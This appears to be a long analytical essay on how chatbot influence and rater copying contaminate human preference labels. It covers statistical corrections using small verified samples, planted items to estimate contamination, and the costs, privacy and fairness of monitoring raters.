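In a hypothetical test, a model is wrong on 200 of 1,000 comparisons and a panel of raters is wrong on 100. If their errors are independent, about 20 overlap, and the model agrees with the panel on 74 percent of items. If all 100 of the panel's errors are also among the model's 200, the two agree on 90 percent. Scoring the model by its agreement with the panel would therefore understate its true accuracy of 80 percent by about 6 points in the first case and overstate it by 10 points in the second.

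A developer can partly compensate for correlation among raters by recruiting people with more varied backgrounds. But if raters of every background use the same few chatbots, this helps less with errors the raters share with the model.

### Whether a preference shaped by AI still counts

One reply is that people have always been influenced by common sources. Raters from the same country may have learned from the same textbooks and read the same newspapers, but their opinions are still their own. On this view, a person who came to like headings by reading chatbot replies really does like them, and a developer who wants to know what people like should count that preference.

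For questions of taste, the reply is mostly right. Readers who are used to chatbots are still real readers, and removing every rater whose taste AI has influenced would leave a group that no longer resembles the product's users.

The reply has limits even there. Paid raters may use chatbots far more than the public does, in which case their tastes are real but unrepresentative. Some acquired tastes are also short-lived. The rise and fall of "delve" suggests that people can tire of a style once they associate it with machines, so users may come to dislike a chatbot trained on this year's preferences by next year.

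It also matters whether a person would stand by a preference if she knew where it came from. Among people whose views Jakesch's assistant contradicted, only 30 percent noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. Someone who learned that a slanted assistant had shifted her opinion might want to reconsider it. Moral judgements are the hardest case, because people disagree about whether moral questions have right answers.

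The reply fails for questions of fact. If a chatbot has wrongly convinced a rater that tenants may legally stop paying rent until the boiler works, her sincerity doesn't make the belief true. Textbook errors do the same kind of harm, and a model trained on those textbooks may share them. AI influence makes the problem worse when the error comes from the system the rater is supposed to check, because she may then approve the mistake she should catch.

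This arrangement can also amplify errors. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people showed a slight bias when judging whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad on average. A model trained on their answers exaggerated the bias, and new participants who saw the model's answers became more biased. The bias did not grow when people interacted only with other people, which counts against treating AI as just another common source.

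Many comparisons involve both taste and fact. A rater choosing between two emails about a boiler judges their tone and whether each states the landlord's duties correctly. A labelling program could ask about these separately. The developer could then accept the answers about tone as current public taste, even if AI had shaped them, and check the answers about the law against a statute.

### Partial remedies

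The easiest remedy is to record raters' AI use. A short form could ask how often they use chatbots, which ones, and whether they have discussed anything like the session's items with one. Raters should fill it in after labeling, so that the questions don't affect their labels. But people may not count the AI summaries above their search results as AI use, and they can't report an influence they didn't notice. They may also understate their use if they think the answer could lose them work, as some of the summary writers in Veselovsky and colleagues' 2023 experiment seem to have done.

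With that information, a developer can compare light and heavy users. If heavy users agree with the model on 75 percent of comparisons and light users on 70 percent, about 1,250 independent comparisons from each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. But chatbots may not have caused it, since heavy users may be younger or do different jobs. Finding no difference wouldn't prove much either, because light users hear the same podcasts and read the same AI-assisted emails as everyone else.

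A fairer test would pay randomly chosen raters to avoid chatbots before the session. Teng's results suggest that two weeks might not be long enough. Some people would also refuse, as METR's programmers did when faced with working without AI.

A developer could also compare today's verified raters with people who gave labels before chatbots were common, by giving today's raters the sentence pairs from Kohli's study and calculating their effective number. If ten raters counted as 5.8 in 2020 and count as 3 now, today's raters share more errors. But they are different people, and views may have changed for reasons other than chatbots. Newer models may also have trained on the old labels, which would make any comparison with those models unreliable. The comparisons developers care about most have no earlier baseline, because nobody in 2020 could rate a 2026 chatbot's replies.

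Warnings have had mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) repeated their diagnosis task and told some participants beforehand that the AI could be wrong. The warned participants picked up less of the AI's bias but still made more errors than people who had worked without it. In the experiments on slanted writing suggestions, warning participants before or after the task did not reduce the effect on their opinions. Warnings may work better on factual tasks, where people can check the AI's answers. Labelling companies also can't warn raters in advance about chatbots they used before being hired.

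Practising without AI first may not help either. In the 2023 diagnosis experiments, one group classified 40 images alone and made few errors. When they then saw the AI's advice, they misclassified 37 percent of the critical images, the same rate as people who had started with the AI.

Tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic or the contents of a statute, are the best remedy because they let a developer measure shared errors directly. This requires answers that don't come from AI. Kohli avoided a newer collection of paired replies because some of its answers were based on agreement between GPT-4o and Claude, and the judges he was testing included models from those families.

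Even with a sound answer key, the result applies only to questions similar to those tested. A rater's errors about tenancy law may be independent of the model's, but the rater may still have learned from a chatbot what a polite email looks like.

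## How large a verified channel must be and what it costs

Checking every label would cost most developers too much, so the usual compromise is a verified channel, a small stream of feedback whose raters and sessions pass checks like those in the earlier sections. The developer uses it to correct a much larger supply of cheap labels from an AI judge or unverified raters.

### Correcting cheap labels with verified ones

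Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a statistical method for combining the two sources:

estimate = average AI label on the large pool + average (human label − AI label) on the small sample

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new chatbot's replies to an old one's. An AI judge compares 100,000 pairs of replies and picks the new chatbot in 60 percent of them. Verified raters and the judge then both label another 2,000 pairs, drawn at random from the same source. In 14 percent of these pairs the judge picks the new chatbot and the rater picks the old one, and in 6 percent the reverse happens, so they disagree on 20 percent overall. The raters pick the new chatbot 8 points less often than the judge does (6 − 14 = −8), so the corrected estimate is 60 − 8 = 52 percent.

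The 95 percent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(V_diff / n + V_AI / N)

Here n is the number of verified labels and N is the number of labels in the large pool. V_diff is the variance of the differences between human and AI labels. For yes/no labels, it equals the disagreement rate minus the square of the average difference, which follows from the formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). In the example, that is 0.20 − 0.08² = 0.194. V_AI, the variance of the AI labels, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The margin is 2.0 points, compared with 2.2 if the developer averaged only the 2,000 human labels.

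That is a small gain for 100,000 AI verdicts. *PPI++* (2023) improves on it by choosing how much weight to give the AI labels, which brings the margin down to about 1.8 points here. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that the number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of roughly R², the square of the correlation between human and AI labels. R² is about 0.37 in the example, so about 1,300 verified labels combined with the AI labels would give the same precision as 2,000 verified labels alone. To save 90 percent of the labels on an evenly balanced question, the AI judge would have to disagree with people on fewer than 3 percent of items.

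The method gives a valid margin however bad the AI judge is, but only if the verified items are a random sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most work in this area assumes the developer does not choose items based on earlier votes. A site that uses its current ranking to pick the next pair of chatbots needs a different version of the method.

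The cheap labels can also come from unverified people. The developer then has verified raters label some of the same items and uses the average difference between the two sets of labels as the correction. This removes the average error in the unverified labels whatever its cause, so it doesn't matter how many of them came from a chatbot. The verified labels have to be genuine, though, because the method can't correct errors in them.

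### When verified labels are copies

Suppose a share c of the supposedly human labels in the small sample are copies of the AI judge's own labels, spread evenly over the items. A copy never disagrees with the judge, and the remaining labels disagree at the true rate, d. So:

measured disagreement = c × 0 + (1 − c) × d = (1 − c)d

With d = 20 percent and c = 30 percent, the developer measures 14 percent. The average difference shrinks by the same factor, from −8 to −5.6 points, so the estimate is 54.4 percent instead of 52 percent.

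Buying more labels from the same source narrows the margin around 54.4 but does not correct the error, because the new labels contain the same share of copies. The copies also make the margin too narrow, because copied labels differ less from the judge's. In the example, the margin falls from 2.0 to 1.6 points, and the resulting range of 52.8 to 56.0 percent excludes the true value.

Contamination can also persuade a developer to buy too few human labels. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out what share of items should get a human label when the AI labels all of them. For yes/no labels with variance V, the best share is:

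share = √((AI price / human price) × d / (V − d))

If an AI label costs 1 cent, a human label costs $5, and opinion is evenly split (V = 0.25), the best share of items to give human labels is 9 percent when the true disagreement rate is 20 percent. A developer who measured 14 percent disagreement instead would calculate 5 percent. A contaminated pilot study therefore makes the AI judge look better and leads the developer to buy fewer of the labels that might reveal the problem.

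The paper also derives a rule that sends people more of the items the AI is likely to get wrong. This makes better use of the money when some items are much harder than others. But raters may be most tempted to ask a chatbot about these items, which therefore need the strictest checks.

### Copies from a different chatbot

Raters may not consult the same model that the developer uses as a judge. If their chatbot disagrees with the judge on a share b of items, the formula becomes:

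measured disagreement = (1 − c)d + c × b

If b is smaller than d, the measurement is still too low, but by less than before. If b equals d, the overall rate is correct by chance, but the copied labels still aren't human opinions and may disagree with the judge on the wrong items. If b is larger than d, the judge looks worse than it is.

Chatbots from different companies are probably similar enough to make the measured disagreement too low. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 300 comparisons from a safety dataset. The models disagreed with the reference labels on 29 percent of items on average, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.60, which implies that any two models disagreed with each other on about 16 percent. With c = 30 percent, a developer would measure about 25 percent disagreement if raters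 copied one of the other models, and 20 percent if they copied the judge itself.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found a similar pattern in the seven collections of essays, dialogues and chatbot answers that AI judges rated on graded scales. In all seven, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. This may be partly because the human raters followed conventions that were missing from the judges' instructions.

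### What 2,000 dollars buys

A developer who wants to know how often an AI judge disagrees with people can buy many cheap labels or fewer verified ones. The example below assumes that the budget is $2,000, the true disagreement rate is 20 percent, and all copied labels come from the judge. The prices and contamination rates are also assumptions.

| | Cheap labels | Verified labels |
|---|---|---|
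| Price per label | $1 | $5 |
| Labels bought | 2,000 | 400 |
| Contamination rate, c | 30% | 5% |
| Disagreement measured, on average | 14% | 19% |
| Bias | 6 points | 1 point |
| Sampling error | 0.8 points | 2.0 points |
| Total error | 6.05 points | 2.2 points |

The bias is the gap between the true 20 percent and the rate that the developer measures on average. The sampling error comes from chance in which items and raters end up in the sample. For a measured rate m and n labels, it is √(m(1 − m)/n). The total is the root mean square error, a measure of how far off a typical result is:

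total error = √(bias² + sampling error²)

The total error is √(6² + 0.78²) for the cheap labels, nearly all of it from bias, and √(1² + 1.96²) for the verified labels, most of it from chance.

The verified labels would remain the better purchase at much higher prices. If they cost p dollars each, the budget buys 2,000/p of them. Their total error equals that of the cheap labels when

0.01² + 0.19 × 0.81 × p / 2,000 = 0.0605²

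which gives p of about $46. At that price the developer can afford only 43 verified labels, and they are as informative about d as 2,000 cheap ones.

The result depends heavily on how contaminated the cheap labels are. If c is 10 percent instead of 30, the cheap labels' total error is also 2.2 points, and the break-even price falls to just under $5. Nobody has measured c for paid preference comparisons, so a developer could easily be in either situation. The budget matters too. With $200, the developer could buy only 40 verified labels at $5 each. Their sampling error of about 6.2 points would nearly cancel the advantage of their smaller bias, and the break-even price would fall to about $5.30.

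The example also suggests a size of about 1,500 labels for the verified channel, which would cost $7,700. At that size, the sampling error falls to 1 point, the same as the bias from 5 percent contamination. Adding labels does not reduce that bias, so beyond 1,500 the developer would gain more by reducing the remaining contamination. A developer who wants separate figures for ten topics, such as law or medicine, needs about 1,500 labels for each.

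### Measuring contamination

A developer who knows c can correct for contamination by dividing the measured disagreement by 1 − c. In the example, 14 / 0.7 gives the true 20 percent. The division also raises the sampling error from 0.8 to 1.1 points, but that is still half the total error of the verified labels, so measuring contamination may be as useful as reducing it.

A developer can estimate c by comparing unverified labels with verified ones. If unverified raters disagree with the judge on 14 percent of items and verified raters on 20 percent, c is 1 − 14/20, or 30 percent. But using this value to correct the same 14 percent only returns the verified raters' 20 percent, so the unverified labels add nothing. The comparison is useful when the developer can apply the estimate to later projects with similar raters and tasks.

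Planted items are a better way to measure c within one project. These are comparisons where popular chatbots reliably pick reply A and almost everyone working alone picks reply B. Suppose 3 percent of supervised raters and 32 percent of unverified raters pick A. If every copied label is A, then c, the share of unverified labels that were copied, is (32 − 3) / (100 − 3), or about 30 percent.

If the developer spends $400 of the $2,000 on 400 planted labels, c has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The other $1,600 buys 1,600 ordinary labels, and the corrected estimate has a total error of about 1.4 points. This is lower than the 2.2 points from verification, but the comparison leaves out the cost of finding the planted items, testing them on supervised raters, and replacing them as chatbots change or raters learn to recognise them.

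All of these corrections assume that raters copy equally often on every kind of item. Suppose people disagree with the judge on 35 percent of hard items and 5 percent of easy ones, with equal numbers of each. If raters copy only on hard items, and copies make up 30 percent of all labels, the measured disagreement is 9.5 percent. Dividing by 0.7, the share of labels that were not copied, gives 13.6 percent, but the true rate is 20 percent. To correct for this, the developer would need planted items at each level of difficulty.

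Survey researchers have another method for questions that people may not answer honestly. In one version, each rater privately flips a coin, answers yes if it lands heads, and otherwise says truthfully whether she used a chatbot on the project. If 65 percent say yes, about 30 percent of raters used one. Nobody can be dismissed for answering yes, because the coin could explain the answer. But this measures the share of raters who used a chatbot, which could be very different from the share of labels they copied from it.

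Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look for copying in the labels themselves. They score each rater by how much she agrees with other raters beyond what a chatbot's answers can explain. Suppose that, on the items where the chatbot picked A, honest raters also pick A 80 percent of the time. A rater who copies the chatbot picks A on all of these items, so she matches an honest rater 80 percent of the time, whether the researchers compare their answers to the same item or to two different items. Her score is the gap between those two rates, which is zero. Two honest raters might agree 90 percent of the time on the same item and 68 percent of the time on different items, because they notice the same bad replies, which gives them a score of 22 points.

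The researchers tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, replacing some raters with simulated cheats. Given one honest rater and one cheat, it ranked the honest rater higher 85 percent of the time on average, compared with 65 to 70 percent for older methods. But the simulated chatbot users copied every label, and the researchers scored them using fresh answers from the same model. The method works less well when the developer guesses the wrong chatbot. It also ranks raters without estimating c, so it is better for deciding whose work to examine than for correcting an average.

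Even a perfect estimate of c can correct only averages. The developer wouldn't know which 600 of 2,000 labels are copies, so building a clean training set or a reliable list of the judge's mistakes would still require verified labels.

### What raters and checks cost

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* surveyed 160 US data workers and found a median wage of $15 an hour. A one-minute comparison costs 25 cents in wages at that rate, and 83 cents at the $50 an hour reported for one OpenAI project in 2026. Buyers pay more because the vendor also has to recruit raters, check their work and make a profit. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses $5 per human judgement to illustrate the cost of evaluation, with no mention of verification. If ordinary labels cost $5 rather than $1, the budget example still holds as long as the verified price and the budget are also five times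 higher.

AI labels cost far less than human labels. In a September 2026 test by Rao and Callison-Burch, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about $20 for roughly 5,000 verdicts, or about 0.4 cents each. GPT-5.6 Luna cost about a tenth as much.

The next table gives illustrative costs of checking people who earn $20 an hour and make one comparison a minute. All the prices are assumptions, not quotes from suppliers.

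| Check | Assumptions | Added cost per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check at sign-up | $2 per rater, who then makes 1,000 comparisons | 0.2 cents |
| Live remote proctor | $24 an hour, watching eight raters at once | 5 cents |
| Supervised room | $1,790 for a morning that produces 1,800 comparisons | 66 cents |

The figure for the room covers four hours' pay for twelve raters ($960), a supervisor ($150), the room and laptops ($500) and travel ($180). Each comparison costs about $1, against 33 cents in wages for the same work at home. The raters' time is the largest item, because they spend part of the morning checking in, waiting and taking breaks.

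A room adds proportionally less to the cost of expert work, because the room and the supervisor cost the same whoever the raters are. If the raters are lawyers who earn $100 an hour and spend ten minutes on each item, the same morning produces 180 labels at about $31 each, less than double the $17 each would cost at home. But experts are harder to bring together in one city, which would raise travel costs.

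On these assumptions, even a supervised room adds less to the price than the fivefold difference in the budget example. The estimate excludes the costs of set-up, empty seats and labels that the developer discards after an incident. These costs matter more for a small project than for a regular one.

### The case for monitoring and the raters' side

Employers have a reasonable case for checking. Mercor says it hires experts for their judgement, and a customer who pays for that judgement does not get it from a copied label. Monitoring can also protect honest raters. If a vendor gives more work to whoever finishes fastest, a rater who reads both replies loses work to one who pastes them into a chatbot.

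Some of the rules go further than this argument requires. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which retells 404 Media's reporting, people who review other contractors' work may not use Grammarly or AI translation even to write comments. Like other blanket bans, this rule mainly burdens people who work in a second language.

The contractor who shared a termination letter told 404 Media, "I just needed a little boost", and said the work had brought no joy. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for Google products, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that companies treat raters as "just little more than employee ID numbers". In the groups' survey, 66 percent of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 percent were paid for such time. More than half of those with a time estimate for each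 task said it was often too short for accurate work. AWU-CWA is a union and TechEquity campaigns on workers' behalf, so both have an interest in these findings, but press accounts of why raters turn to chatbots also mention short deadlines.

Longer deadlines might therefore prevent some AI use without surveillance. An extra 20 seconds per comparison costs 11 cents at $20 an hour, a sixth of the added cost of the supervised room. A vendor could test this by giving randomly chosen raters more time and comparing their answers to planted items with those of other raters.

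Surveillance takes up raters' time and also intrudes on their privacy. Screenshots can capture private messages, and a camera at home can film other people who live there. Typing records can reveal a rater's health, mood and identity. Condrey argues that typing patterns count as biometric data under Article 9 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. That article covers health data and biometric data used to identify a particular person, so it would probably apply to a program that recognises a rater by her typing rhythm but not to one that only counts how often she pastes text.

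A vendor can avoid much of this risk by storing less data. It could record whether the rater pasted anything instead of logging every keystroke, and delete recordings once the dispute period has passed. Consent is a weaker safeguard when a rater's income depends on giving it, as the rulings on paid iris scans suggest.

### Wrongful accusations

The contractor with the termination letter admitted using AI, so that case doesn't show that vendors dismiss innocent people. But frequent checks make some false accusations almost certain. If a weekly check wrongly flags 0.5 percent of honest raters, and its errors are independent from week to week, about 12 percent of honest raters will be flagged at least once in six months. The check may instead repeatedly flag the same honest raters, such as those with an unusual writing style. Fewer people would then be wrongly flagged, but they would find it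 much harder to clear their names.

Secrecy makes this worse. Reviewers on the OpenAI project may not tell raters why they suspect them of using AI, so an innocent rater doesn't know what she has to disprove.

A fairer procedure would offer a flagged rater a paid, supervised session with similar items. If she agrees with popular chatbots about as often under supervision as she did at home, the suspicion is probably wrong, although a one-morning session can detect only heavy copying. Meanwhile, the vendor could leave her labels out of the test set without dismissing her. Estimating c for the whole group is even gentler, because the developer can correct an average without accusing anyone.

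### People the checks exclude

Every check shuts out some honest raters. A passport check excludes people without documents, and a supervised room excludes many who live far away, care for children or can't travel. Locked-down laptops may block the screen readers, magnifiers and dictation programs that disabled people use. Showing the text as an image to prevent copying also stops a screen reader from reading it aloud.

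Checks that exclude people are unfair to those who lose the work, and they can also make the labels less accurate. Suppose the checks exclude 15 percent of the people whose opinions the developer wants, and those people disagree with the AI judge on 40 percent of items, compared with 20 percent for everyone else. The true disagreement rate is then 23 percent, but the 400 verified labels in the budget example still give an estimate of about 19 percent. The estimate's total error rises from 2.2 to 4.5 points, and doubling the number of labels would reduce it only to about 4.2.

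If the checks leave too few raters from a group, the developer can give that group's labels more weight, but this doesn't work if the group is missing altogether. To avoid excluding people, a vendor could accept several kinds of document, test its locked laptops with common assistive software, and let raters who cannot travel work remotely with a live proctor.
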